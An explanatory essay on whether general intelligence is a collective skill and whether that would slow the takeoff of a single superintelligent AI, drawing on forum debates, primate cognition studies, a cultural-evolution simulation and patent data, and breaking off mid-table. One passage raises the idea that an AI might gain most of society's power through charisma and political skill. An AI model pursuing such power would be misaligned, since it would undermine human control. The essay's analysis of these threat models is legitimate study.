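# Is general intelligence a collective skill, and would that slow the takeoff of a single superintelligent AI?

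## What the claim says and where it comes from

A superintelligence is an AI that far outperforms the best humans across nearly all cognitive work. Many writers on AI risk fear that the first such system would improve itself so fast that nobody else could keep up. One objection is that people rarely invent alone. They take ideas from others, alter them a little and pass them on, so the ability to invent lies mostly in the network and only slightly in any one person. If that is right, a single superintelligent AI would gain much less power than its ability suggests and could not outpace the rest of the world on its own.

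The plainest statement of the objection is *Argument for a powerful AI being unlikely*, a comment on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI risk. It replied to "Top 9+2 myths about AI risk", a list posted there in 2015 by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The commenter thought that the usual fears assume a "lone hero inventor", someone who pursues goals alone and whom an AI could vastly outdo. In the commenter's model, intelligence is mainly the social skill of taking apart other people's ideas, playing with them and putting them back together. Humankind as a whole does the inventing, and each brain is a node in a network of people who send each other slightly modified ideas. The commenter argued that a node with an IQ of 10,000 would not become very powerful or make the network very powerful, and that even a friendly AI with human help would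 not quickly solve mortality.

The 10,000 is a figure of speech. IQ scores rank people against a population, with 15 points to the standard deviation, so an IQ of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above the average, far beyond the range where the scale means anything. The commenter is arguing that total output will barely change however capable one member becomes.

The commenter supports this claim with an argument about concepts. People think in concepts, which keep changing as people talk. "Atom" once meant something indivisible, then a little ball with parts, then whatever quantum physics describes. The commenter argues that a brain alone in the universe would have nothing to understand, and that even a tinkering genius with no interest in talk would need goals, which require concepts, which require other people. This argument is better at explaining where concepts come from than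 at showing that new ones must always come from other people. A machine that has read what physicists wrote about atoms already has the concept. The commenter would have to show that the machine could not keep revising it alone, for instance by testing it in its own experiments, but says little about this except that lone intelligence is almost a contradiction in terms.

### Takeoff and the lone inventor

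The scenario this claim disputes goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 paper by the British mathematician Irving John Good. Its opening sentence says that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. Good meant a machine that far surpasses the intellectual activities of "any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this accelerating feedback loop an intelligence explosion. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to control it. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes this passage, including the proviso. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*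 traces the idea later named the singularity to Good's paper.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, a slow one years to decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the question a simple form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Katja Grace summarised chapter by chapter for an online reading group. Her *Superintelligence 6* (2014) has the formula:

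growth in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected optimization power to rise during takeoff and thought recalcitrance would probably fall. He concluded that a fast or medium takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one. Grace laid out his reasoning step by step but said she did not think it was sound.

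The objection from networks concerns the numerator, optimization power. Once an AI does most of the work of improving AI, each improvement adds optimization power, which leads to further improvement. If the work is instead done by a worldwide network in which the AI is one contributor, a better AI raises the numerator only slightly, and there is no intelligence explosion.

Good compared his machine with any single man, but computers are the work of thousands of people, in firms that buy parts and methods from other firms. A machine that outperforms every individual engineer has not yet outperformed the industry, which makes the next machine. To get from outperforming each engineer to outperforming the industry, the picture of the lone inventor depends on the assumptions that ability belongs to individuals and that an individual with enough of it can do without the help that less able ones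 rely on.

Superintelligence also comes in more than one form, and the objection does not press equally on all of them. Bostrom distinguished three, which Grace sets out in *Superintelligence 5* (2014):

- A **speed superintelligence** does what a human mind does, only much faster. A passage that organism.earth collects from Bostrom has a brain emulation running at ten thousand times biological speed, reading a book in a few seconds and writing a PhD thesis in an afternoon.
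- A **collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any present system. Adding members improves it, and so does organising them better. Corporations come closest among existing things, according to AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent*, though Bostrom kept the term for systems much more powerful than any current human group.
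- A **quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans can do work that other animals cannot.

The node with an IQ of 10,000 is a quality superintelligence, and perhaps a fast one as well. The commenter does not deny that such a mind could exist, but argues that only the collective form counts for much in invention, and that humanity already has a weak version of it. Bostrom's chapter contains an answer to this. He argues that the three forms differ in what he called direct reach, the tasks each is good at, but share the same indirect reach, because each could eventually build the others. A brilliant mind without a network would therefore design one for itself. The commenter has to reply that designing a network of minds is itself an invention, and so requires a network and time.

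Grace's own notes on the chapter raise further problems for the objection. A collective gains only on tasks that split into parallel parts, communication between the parts adds overhead, and none of its members can be as quick as a comparable fast mind. It seems to follow that a comparable speed superintelligence can do anything a collective can do at least as well. For example, a person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one. Grace saw one exception, the different knowledge and approaches that members bring to a group, but partly withdrew it because a single fast system could take up different approaches at different times.

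A mind that runs a thousand times faster gets through a thousand years of research in one, but all of it is done by one researcher with the same training and blind spots. Speed can substitute for having many researchers if the mind can shed that training and those blind spots at will. Otherwise, the commenter has found a benefit of numbers that speed does not provide.

### The argument in four premises

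Put in order, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Inventions are recombinations: people make new ideas and devices by putting together ones they got from others.
2. How much a network invents depends on its size and on how well its members connect.
3. The ability of any one member adds little to what the network invents.
4. An AI would join the network as one member among many.

Therefore a single AI, however able, takes off slowly.

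These premises can fail separately. Premise 1 would be true and premise 2 false if all inventions were recombinations of existing ideas, but one well-read mind could combine them alone in a library. Invention would then depend on the stock of ideas within reach rather than the number of people exchanging them.

The step from the network's size to the unimportance of its members is easier to miss. Suppose, for illustration, that a million researchers contribute equally and that their contributions add up. If an AI worth ten thousand of them joins, output rises by one per cent, which fits the commenter's claim. If the AI is worth ten million of them, output rises elevenfold, and almost all of it comes from the AI. Size matters in both cases, as premise 2 says, so premise 3 also needs a limit on what one member can contribute, however able it is. The commenter names no mechanism that would impose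 such a limit, though one might exist if a member can work only with the ideas that others send it, or if others have to test and absorb what it produces before anyone can build on it.

Premise 4, the single-node assumption, drew the sharpest reply on the forum. Another reader pointed out that two programs can run on one computer and talk to each other, and asked why an AI should not consist of many communicating AIs. The commenter immediately conceded that a "robotic super-humankind" could outcompete people, but then argued that the hardware would be expensive.

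Even if all four premises are true, they concern only invention, and an AI might gain power by other means. Vadim Kosoy argued in a comment on Kaj Sotala's essay *Disjunctive AI scenarios* (2017) that human society owes part of its power to its size, but its members hold that power very unevenly, so an AI with enough charisma and political skill might end up holding most of it without outinventing anybody. The premises also limit only how far one member can pull ahead of the rest, not how fast the whole network advances, and a network that fills up with AIs might advance very fast.

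Another reader shared the commenter's expectation of a soft, distributed explosion, but replied that a bad enough malfunction deserves safeguards even if it is rare and the most likely malfunction is mild. Printer engineers, for example, tolerate paper jams but not fires. The reply doesn't dispute the argument's premises, but it implies that the argument would have to be close to certain, not just probable, to be a reason to stop worrying.

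### Three theses that go under one name

"Intelligence is collective" can mean at least three things, and writers on the subject slide between them.

The claim can mean that human ability is learned from others. A person who grew up with no one to copy or listen to would invent very little. An AI system that has learned from human writing fits this thesis, because it also learned from others. The thesis explains why such a system needed humanity to get started, but it does not establish whether the system needs humanity to continue.

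The claim can mean that invention needs many minds, because no single mind, however well taught, explores widely enough or makes enough varied attempts. That would limit a lone AI but not a company that runs a million of them, since the thesis doesn't require the minds to be human.

Or it can mean that those minds must be human. Only this reading makes an AI dependent on human society, and it is the hardest of the three to defend, because a defender has to name something that humans have and that AIs can neither copy nor discover themselves. The 2015 commenter gives no argument for it and seems to infer it from the word "node", since if an AI is one node in *our* network, the other nodes are humans.

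In passages that Sotala quotes from *Reflections on Intelligence*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding, who wrote the book, argues that most of what people do in the economy isn't written down anywhere. This know-how ranges from turning the right knobs on an oil rig to reading faces. It is stored in brains, muscles and organisations, and nobody can deduce it from a few principles, so he concludes that any system trying to expand the economy has to work with the people who have it.

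Sotala found this compelling, but less so than a few years earlier. He argued that tacit knowledge is essentially pattern recognition, which machine learning had become good at. Computers were already better than people at recognising faces, and DeepMind's software had improved power usage efficiency by 15 per cent at Google's data centres, which engineers had already optimised heavily. Where data were missing, firms would have a reason to install sensors and collect them. But in each of these examples somebody had recorded the relevant facts, so they show only that a machine can pick up tacit knowledge once a firm pays for the record, and most of an economy has no such record. Sotala also assumed several decades of such automation before AI reached human generality. If AI gets there sooner, firms will have captured less of the know-how, and more of Vinding's argument will hold.

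Another reader of the essay thought slow manufacturing and transport were the stronger consideration, enough at least to rule out a takeoff within minutes or days. That may well be right, but it is a different kind of dependence from reliance on collective skill, because a factory that takes six months to build delays people and machines alike.

### Where the argument comes from

The commenter asked whether anyone had considered the argument before, and several writers had reached it independently. A reply pointed to the 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which Hanson held that improvement would spread across an economy of many systems instead of accumulating in one. J. Storrs Hall's paper *Engineering Utopia* argued that an AI would do best to specialise and trade. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) starts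 from Good's passage and has a section on local versus distributed intelligence explosions. Vinding's book restated the case by comparing humans with chimpanzees, and Sotala, who named Hanson and Hall as forerunners, thought it the most eloquent version so far. In 2017 François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published an essay against the intelligence explosion that also located most of human intelligence in civilisation and comparatively little in the brain.

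The newest full statement of the claim comes from three members of a Google research team, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026). In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, they call the idea of a single mind improving itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong" in its most basic assumption. Their main evidence is historical. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new social units, not better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the group. Language let knowledge accumulate across generations without anyone having to reconstruct all of it. Writing, law and bureaucracy then built social intelligence into institutions. A Sumerian scribe keeping grain accounts, for example, worked within a system that was functionally more intelligent than he was.

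The first item on that list fits badly because it involves a change in individual hardware. Evans and colleagues base it on Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis, which ties the size of a primate's group to the size of its neocortex. On Dunbar's account, brains and groups grew together. The later cases fit better, since a scribe's brain was presumably no better than his grandfather's. They show that social organisation can produce a leap while brains are changing far too slowly to matter. But AI hardware and software are still changing, so we cannot infer from these cases what happens when social organisation and the individual systems change at once.

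The three authors then describe present-day language models as trained on the accumulated output of human social life. They report, from an earlier study of their own, that models trained to reason produce something like a debate inside a single chain of thought. They also describe agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves and can copy themselves, give the copies different subtasks and recombine the results. They expect the next explosion to come from eight billion humans interacting with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions, with intelligence "growing like a city". They therefore think that policies meant to prevent a monolithic singularity may target a technology that will never exist. They argue that the effort should go into institutions, meaning roles, norms and checks under which agents and people watch each other, much as a courtroom works regardless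 of who the judge is.

Evans and colleagues keep in full the 2015 argument's theses that ability is learned and that invention needs many minds. They drop the thesis that those minds must be human, and say outright that most of the minds in the next intelligence explosion will be non-biological. They keep humans in the loop for a constitutional reason, which is that no concentration of intelligence should regulate itself. They also drop the assumption that an AI is a single node, since an agent that can split into a society when a problem is hard is hardly one member among many. They still expect an explosion, taking it for granted that intelligence will become radically more powerful, and do not conclude that takeoff will be slow.

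Petter Holme, who studies networks, replied to Evans and his co-authors the same month in a blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026). He calls the post friendly chatter but disagrees with most of their argument. He argues that human groups produce collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence, and that the public debate about AI supplies daily examples. Academic science yields less and less per unit of investment, which suggests to Holme that collective intelligence does not really scale. He speculates that collective intelligence once outweighed collective stupidity, bringing humanity to its present state of knowledge, and that the two now balance. If so, neither people nor societies of agents would get much further. Holme presents this only as a possibility that nobody has ruled out.

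His appeal to diminishing returns is weaker than it looks, because the decline in advances per scientist has rival explanations with opposite implications for AI. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, Phil Goetz reported that significant advances per scientist had fallen by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, using four different lists of advances. He had not put the analysis online, so the figure deserves some caution. Goetz blamed organisation, because attention within a field is limited and most papers go unread. Others answered that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. One of them, a physicist, worked on graphene, where the first measurements had won a Nobel prize and were simple enough for many laboratories to make. Within a few years, a publishable experiment required stacking graphene, boron nitride and more graphene with almost perfect cleanliness.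 If Goetz is right, a better organised collective of AIs could escape the decline, and he thought that fixing the organisation of science would be enough to produce something like a fast singularity. But if the remaining discoveries are harder, any mind would face the same difficulty, though a more capable one might still get through it sooner.

Holme also thinks people should stop arguing about AI from analogies with human society, though he admits that he has just done so himself. Today's agents resemble people because people built them as models of people, but commercial pressure may soon make them less alike. This objection applies to Evans and colleagues, and at least as much to the 2015 commenter, whose case consists of an observation about human inventors and the word "node". The human evidence still has some value, but its relevance to AI depends on why each finding holds. If inventors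 need a crowd because lives are short and talk is slow, that is weak evidence about software that can share memories and copy itself. But if they need one because nobody can tell in advance which combination of ideas will work, an AI is in the same position.

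## Where human ability comes from

A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and humans have so much more power that chimpanzees depend on them for protection. People who expect a fast takeoff often treat this as a precedent. They argue that a fairly quick change in the brain brought an enormous change in power, so an improvement in an AI might do the same. The objection from networks is that humans outdo chimpanzees mainly because they learn from each other. If so, the precedent is about societies, and a better brain with no society around it would have achieved little.

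In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding grants that humans beat chimpanzees on many individual tests, though chimpanzees have better working memory and win at some maze games. He thinks the differences between individual humans and chimpanzees that best explain the gap are that humans can learn language, are strongly inclined to learn from others, and cooperate unusually well within their group. These traits made possible symbolic language and technology that each generation improves, neither of which any chimpanzee has. Both took thousands of years of culture to develop. Early humans could presumably have learned mathematics about as well as we can, but they had nobody to teach them. On this view, thirty people who grew up cut off from all culture would rule the Earth no more than thirty chimpanzees do.

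Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard, has argued for the same view using cases of explorers who starved where local people lived well. The explorers' brains were presumably as good as anyone's, but they lacked what the locals had learned from their elders. *What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) adds evidence from history. Human brains probably stopped growing some 200,000 years ago, so people with brains of roughly the same size developed everything since, from farming to vaccines. Many societies traditionally counted "1, 2, 3, many", and schoolchildren who have learned fractions and decimals now solve problems that would have defeated the cleverest members of those societies. In rural American towns, IQ scores rose early in the twentieth century as schools, roads and railways arrived. Henrich and Muthukrishna call a population whose members learn from each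 other a collective brain, and conclude that human brilliance comes from sharing information rather than from innate brainpower.

All of this evidence compares humans with other humans. The explorers and the locals had the same innate brainpower, so comparing them cannot show how much both groups depended on it. Finding out what the brain itself contributes requires comparing species. A chimpanzee living among the same elders would not have learned to live as the locals did.

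### Children and apes on the same tests

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compares two hypotheses. If humans have more general intelligence than apes, young children should outperform apes by about the same margin on every kind of task. If humans are instead specialised for learning from others, children who have not yet had any schooling should lead only on social tasks. They would gain their lead on other tasks later, through what their social skills let them learn.

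The team tested 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, and 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia. Each did 16 tasks over several days, for a total of three to five hours. On the physical tasks, they had to track a hidden reward while its container moved, judge which of two quantities was larger, or pull in a reward with a stick. On the social tasks, they had to solve a problem after watching someone else do it, use a person's cues to find a reward, or work out what someone was trying and failing to do. This last task tests theory of mind, the understanding of what others see and want.

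| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks, overall** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social tasks, overall** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the children's lead over the chimpanzees was social. The averages support this, but they rest on some very short tests. The social learning scale had only three trials, yet it accounts for about two thirds of the gap between children and chimpanzees on the social tests. The tie on causality depends on a single trial with a stick, in which 74 per cent of the chimpanzees succeeded and only 23 per cent of the children. On the other three causality tasks, where they had to make a judgement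 before handling anything, the children averaged 80 per cent and the chimpanzees 63.

The team noticed this pattern and offered a second interpretation of its results. Humans may be set apart by a general ability to understand hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. The team thought this ability probably evolved for understanding people and later extended to the physical world. Even so, it would be an ability of individuals, as useful to a lone inventor as to a pupil.

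*Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes* (de Waal, Boesch, Horner and Whiten, 2008) made the best-known objection. A human ran every test, so only the children dealt with their own species. The children also sat with a parent and heard instructions, while the apes were alone and confined. In a published reply, Herrmann's team said that the parent and the instructions would have helped on physical tasks too, so they could not explain a gap found only on social tasks. The team added that the children had been shyer than the apes, and that the one existing study comparing human and ape demonstrators had found no difference. Haun (2016) still thought that apes might perform more like children if a study matched both the barriers and the species of the demonstrator.

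The reply also conceded that apes do learn socially, but often prefer to reach the result in their own way, while children follow the exact method. The apes' score of 10 per cent may therefore partly reflect what they chose to do as well as what they could learn. Tomasello (2018), one of Herrmann's co-authors, wrote that later research had made him soften his earlier conclusion that chimpanzees copy only results while children copy actions. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* reviews later experiments, which also found that chimpanzees look in advance towards the place where another agent wrongly believes an object is.

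The tie between children and chimpanzees on physical tasks has a different problem. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to find their results largely comparable to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reported a similar result for birds. If monkeys and ravens score about as well as chimpanzees, the tests are a crude measure of general intelligence, and a tie is weak evidence that children and chimpanzees are equally intelligent. The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, while the children were two and a half, with years of brain growth ahead. The study therefore can't be used to determine whether people later pull ahead on physical problems because somebody teaches them or because their brains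 mature.

The study gives good evidence that human children are unusually strong social learners from early on, but much weaker evidence that social learning is their only unusual strength.

### A simulation of how culture begins

Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, used a computer simulation to study how the difference arose, which experiments on living species cannot show. They hypothesize that brains evolved to store and manage useful knowledge, whether an animal gets it by individual learning (trial, error and reasoning) or by social learning (copying others). Each simulated agent has a brain of size *b* and an amount of knowledge *a*, which cannot exceed *b*. Every generation goes through four stages.

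1. **Birth.** An agent inherits from its single parent, with occasional mutations, its brain size, its tendency to copy instead of learning alone, its tendency to copy adults other than the parent, and its skill at picking knowledgeable ones. Groups with more knowledge can support more members.
2. **Learning.** An agent that learns alone gains about *ζb*, where *ζ* (zeta) is the efficiency of individual learning. An agent that copies someone with knowledge *a* gains about *τa*, where *τ* (tau) is the fidelity of copying. In a first round it can copy only its parent. In a second it can copy other adults, or learn alone again.
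3. **Migration.** One agent in ten moves to another group.
4. **Selection.** The risk of dying before reproducing starts at *b*²/10,000, so a brain twice as large is four times as dangerous to own. Knowledge lowers the risk, and *λ* (lambda) sets how much. The team reads a high *λ* as a rich environment, where a little knowledge brings in a lot of food.

The main runs started with 50 groups of ten agents, all with small, empty brains and no tendency to copy. They lasted 200,000 generations, which corresponds to five or six million years of human evolution.

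Copying works better than learning alone when *τa* is greater than *ζb*. For example, an agent with a brain of size 12 (*b*) that learns alone with an efficiency of 0.5 (*ζ*) gains 6 units of knowledge. If it instead copies an adult with 10 units (*a*) at a fidelity of 0.9 (*τ*), it gains about 9. But at the start nobody has any knowledge to copy, so some agents have to learn alone first. In the runs that began with only copiers, individual learners quickly took over, and copying recovered only after those learners had built up enough knowledge to copy.

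The average copy is never better than the original, since *τ* is at most 1. Knowledge can still grow because copies vary. A few are better than the original by luck, and agents that are good at choosing whom to copy learn these better versions and pass them on. Cumulative culture is knowledge that builds up over generations beyond what one individual could work out in a lifetime. In the study, a population counted as having it if an average member would have less than one chance in a thousand of reaching the group's average knowledge alone.

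Few combinations of the model's settings produced cumulative culture. Copying had to be very accurate, with a fidelity of nearly 100 per cent in runs that began with individual learners and about 85 per cent in runs that began with copiers. The higher figure may be exaggerated, because the researchers deliberately made social learning difficult. The environment had to be rich enough for the benefits of knowledge to outweigh the burden of a large brain. Reproductive skew, the degree to which a few individuals have most of the offspring, had to be low, though not zero. Where the most knowledgeable agents had far more offspring than the rest, selection favoured big-brained agents that learned alone, the variety that copying needs disappeared, and many populations died out.

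The remaining condition was that individuals were already good at learning alone. Copying had difficulty spreading among individuals who were too good at it. Copying could still prevail if they were too poor at it, but brains stayed smaller and populations knew less. Muthukrishna and colleagues say that social learners benefit from "smart ancestors" and suggest that ours were perhaps about as inventive as chimpanzees.

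This qualifies the later claim by Henrich and Muthukrishna that human brilliance does not come from innate brainpower. In their own model, individual ability helps start culture. A larger brain also makes an agent better at learning alone, even if the brain grew because of the benefits of copying. The team assumed this link between brain size and learning alone rather than deriving it, so the model cannot show whether the extra brain tissue was for learning alone or for copying.

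The simulation shows only how humans could have come about. Its results roughly match some patterns in real animals. Among species that rely on copying, brain size and group size correlate at 0.72 in the model and at 0.48 to 0.61 in primates. The correlations between brain size and length of youth are 0.17 in the model and 0.61 in primates, though the two measures of youth differ slightly. The model also represents knowledge as a single quantity, so agents cannot combine ideas. It therefore provides no evidence on whether inventions are recombinations of existing ideas.

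The model does bear on what one exceptional member could do. Take a group whose members each have knowledge of 10, and add an agent with a brain of 80. If it only copied its neighbours, most of that brain would stay empty. But if it can fill half its brain by learning alone, it reaches 40, four times what anyone else knows. The network doesn't limit what it can find out. In the model, such agents don't take over because a brain that size carries a 64 per cent risk of early death before knowledge reduces it. The model also assumes that an agent's discoveries grow in proportion to the size of its brain, which may not hold for real minds.

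### Inventing culture and absorbing it

Henrich treats people's ability to invent as modest and their ability to absorb what others have invented as the human speciality. His account depends on a clear distinction between these abilities, which may not exist. A pupil learning to make a bow has to work out what each step is for and which of the teacher's movements are accidental, and this takes much the same reasoning as inventing.

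Some evidence from apes supports the doubt. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean ones. All lived in similar zoo conditions, and the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. The researchers suggest that selection for learning from others also improves learning alone. Because the study compared only two species, some other difference between them might be responsible, but the result is what we would expect if learning from others and learning alone rely on some of the same mental processes.

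On the other side, Moore (2025), in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, discusses the hypothesis that human infants learn to attend to other people because they are slow to gain control of their bodies. A curious young chimpanzee can go off and explore, while a human infant that cannot yet get around has to watch its caregivers, and the habit lasts. If this is right, part of the human advantage in social learning comes from what infants attend to, and that part could in principle exist without any extra power to reason.

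Humans also had to invent their culture, since no other species was there to teach them. That took individual ability, but not much genius, because lucky variations in copying produce a good part of the improvement in the simulation. The apes that Herrmann's team tested had grown up in close contact with people, yet did not take up human culture. Culture and the brain to absorb it each do little without the other. If their effects multiply, it makes no sense to ask which of the two explains human power, just as it makes no sense to ask whether the length or the width of a field explains its area.

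### Three forecasts from the same history

Vinding concludes that a sudden takeoff by one AI is unlikely. He calls the move from no science to science, or from no accumulating technology to some, a "zero-to-one" step. It can happen only once, and later advances only add to what exists. The step also took thousands of years of cultural development, so he sees no reason to expect a better brain in one machine to produce a comparable leap on its own.

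He is right that an AI cannot repeat the step from having no culture to having some, since an AI that has read human writing begins with the culture. But by his own account, the gap opened between early humans and modern ones, whose brains were much the same. So most of human power came from thousands of years of growth after accumulation had begun, and nothing in the history suggests that this growth is nearly over. Vinding calls further improvements merely quantitative, but an AI that made several centuries' worth of them in ten years would still leave everyone else far behind. The timescale of thousands of years would not apply to an AI, because it reflects how fast people teach, travel and replace one another.

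Vinding also uses chess to argue that the best humans are already close to the upper limit of ability. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, a beginner has about 300 points, Magnus Carlsen reached 2882, and the best possible machine is estimated at around 3600. But by Vinding's own figure, a player rated 700 points below an opponent wins only about 1.5 per cent of the time. Chess ability is also capped at perfect play, and he accepts that chess is only one limited game.

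The simulation could also suggest the opposite forecast, a sudden jump. In the model, selection favors knowledge in every generation, yet only a few populations take off. This weakens a common reason for dismissing human evolution as a precedent, which is that evolution did not select for technological power, whereas AI companies constantly work on capability and should therefore improve it steadily. AI research may likewise find the right mixture of individual and social learning, after which progress would build on itself.

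The threshold in the model is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it separates runs with different settings and does not show how abruptly any one population changed. Copying matters so much in the model because large brains have major drawbacks and their knowledge is lost at death. Software can keep what it has learned and pass on exact copies of itself, so AI developers start with the faithful copying that was hardest for the simulated populations to achieve. Any jump from copying alone would therefore already have happened, though progress in AI might still be sudden for some other reason.

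The alignment researcher Quintin Pope argues that the human case should not count for either side. His essay *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* takes its title from a fear that AI systems will abruptly gain broad abilities during training, much as humans did on evolution's timescale. Pope attributes the human jump to culture, which lets people pass on some of what they learn. Without culture, everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes, which change very slowly, reach the next generation. A brain that makes two updates a second for twenty years makes about 1.2 billion per generation. If culture saved only one ten-thousandth of what those updates teach, knowledge would still accumulate roughly 100,000 times faster than genes can change.

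On this account, culture let humans keep a vast amount of learning that had previously been lost. AI developers lose nothing on that scale, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model and do not run billions of steps of learning only to delete the result. Each new model starts from scratch, but it uses several times more computing power than the last, so reusing earlier training would help only modestly. Pope concludes that AI will not make a sudden jump like the human one, because AI development has no comparable loss to fix.

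The figure of 100,000 is rough, because it compares counts of updates in a brain with single steps of evolution, and nobody knows how much useful information either one carries. But the argument would hold even if the figure were far off, because it depends only on a great deal of learning being wasted in one case and little in the other. Pope also accepts that a fast takeoff could happen in other ways. AI systems might come to contribute more to AI research than humans do, or they might gather their own new training data, for instance by running rapid cycles of biological experiments. He expects either route to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture, because neither would suddenly unleash a process many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it.

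The weak point in Pope's argument is his assumption that AI has no backlog of unshared learning. If a system's internal settings stay fixed while people use it, whatever it works out during a task is lost when the task ends, unless somebody saves it or trains a later model on it. Millions of copies could lose a great deal this way, much as animals lose what they have learned when they die. A method that let all the copies keep and share what they learned would release that backlog. It would probably be much smaller than the one that culture released, since firms can already store the records and train on them. How much smaller depends on how much of that learning firms still discard, and Pope's comparison with evolution cannot provide that figure.

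## How new inventions are built from older ones

The argument from networks starts from the premise that people invent things by recombining older ideas and devices. The light bulb is a good test because schoolchildren still learn that Thomas Edison invented it. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) lists its ingredients as electricity, a heated filament, an inert gas and a glass bulb. Edison invented none of them. People had been blowing glass for about two thousand years, and experimenters had made wires glow with electric current since the early nineteenth century. His first bulbs held a vacuum instead of a gas, which he created with a type of mercury pump that the chemist Hermann Sprengel had devised in 1865.

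Others had already combined these parts before Edison. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, report at least 22 inventors of incandescent bulbs before the versions that made Edison and his British rival Joseph Swan famous. Edison still needed a better filament. He tried thousands of materials with the rest of the apparatus before one worked, according to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on the economics of recombination. The finished bulb then became a component of desk lamps, spotlights and headlights.

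Muthukrishna and Henrich count recombination as one of three main sources of innovation. Another is incremental improvement. Gutenberg, for example, improved the printing press a little, but they think his real contribution was to popularise existing techniques. The third is serendipity. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin when a mould drifted in through an open window and killed his bacteria. Percy Spencer found the basis of the microwave oven when radar equipment melted a chocolate bar in his pocket. These discoverers also had to recognise what they had seen. Charles Goodyear had already learned from a rubber company what was wrong with ordinary rubber when he accidentally let some touch a hot stove and found that it hardened instead of melting.

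Serendipity fits poorly with the idea that invention is collective. Fleming had learned bacteriology from others, but he got the idea of penicillin from a mould. A lone AI with a laboratory could also make discoveries by accident, and it would make more of them if it ran more experiments. It is unclear how often luck matters, since Muthukrishna and Henrich rely on case studies and say they know of no systematic comparison.

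### Two centuries of patents

Patent records can be used to count the technologies in an invention. The US Patent Office gives every patent one or more codes for the technologies that make it new. There are about 161,000 codes, and some are very specific, such as the one for using superconductors above 30 kelvin for measuring or testing. Youn and colleagues analysed the codes of patents granted between 1790 and 2010.

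The team found that 77 per cent of the patents carried at least two codes. The share with only one fell from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12 per cent by the end of the period. The team also checked whether each patent's combination of codes had appeared before, and counted the patent as a refinement if it had. About 60 per cent of patents brought a new combination and 40 per cent reused an old one, and this ratio stayed roughly constant for almost two hundred years. New codes became much rarer after about 1870, so the set of technologies hardly grew even as inventors patented at a growing rate.

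This is good evidence that recombination is common, though the method makes that result more likely. Examiners who must describe every invention with a fixed list of codes will describe most as combinations, just as nearly every new sentence consists of old words. The patent office also reclassifies old patents whenever it adds a code, so a technology that examiners first recognised decades after its invention counts as an old one. Some recent technologies may not have their codes yet. Both effects would make new technologies look rarer in later years than they were.

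A list of parts can also leave out the most important step. Youn and colleagues break the laser down into reflective cavities, a medium that amplifies light, and a supply of light at the right wavelength. But nobody would have put these together without the theory of stimulated emission, which Einstein published in 1917. The premise that new inventions are built from older ones stays true if the theory counts as another ingredient, but if every idea counts, the premise is true of almost anything and we learn little from it about who can invent.

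The codes also don't record whether the inventor got the ingredients from a library or from colleagues. The patents therefore support the first premise but leave open whether invention needs a network of people.

### How fast combinations multiply

A set of *n* ideas has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 different pairs. A hundred ideas give 4,950 pairs and two hundred give 19,900, so doubling the ideas roughly quadruples the pairs. Most pairs are useless, like the essay's chicken ice cream or the espresso-making toothbrushes suggested by Youn and colleagues. The 161,000 patent codes allow about 13 billion pairs, far more than all the patents the office has ever granted, and there are even more combinations of three or more codes.

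The essay works through an example in which one pair of ideas in a hundred is useful and every useful pair becomes a new idea that can be combined again. The table continues the example, rounding down at each step. The last column uses the essay's assumption that testing one pair costs a million dollars.

| Round | Ideas available | New pairs to test | Cost of testing them all |
|---|---|---|---|
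| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | $5 billion |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 | $6 billion |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 | $11 billion |
| 3 | 316 | 28,034 | $28 billion |
| 4 | 596 | 127,540 | $128 billion |
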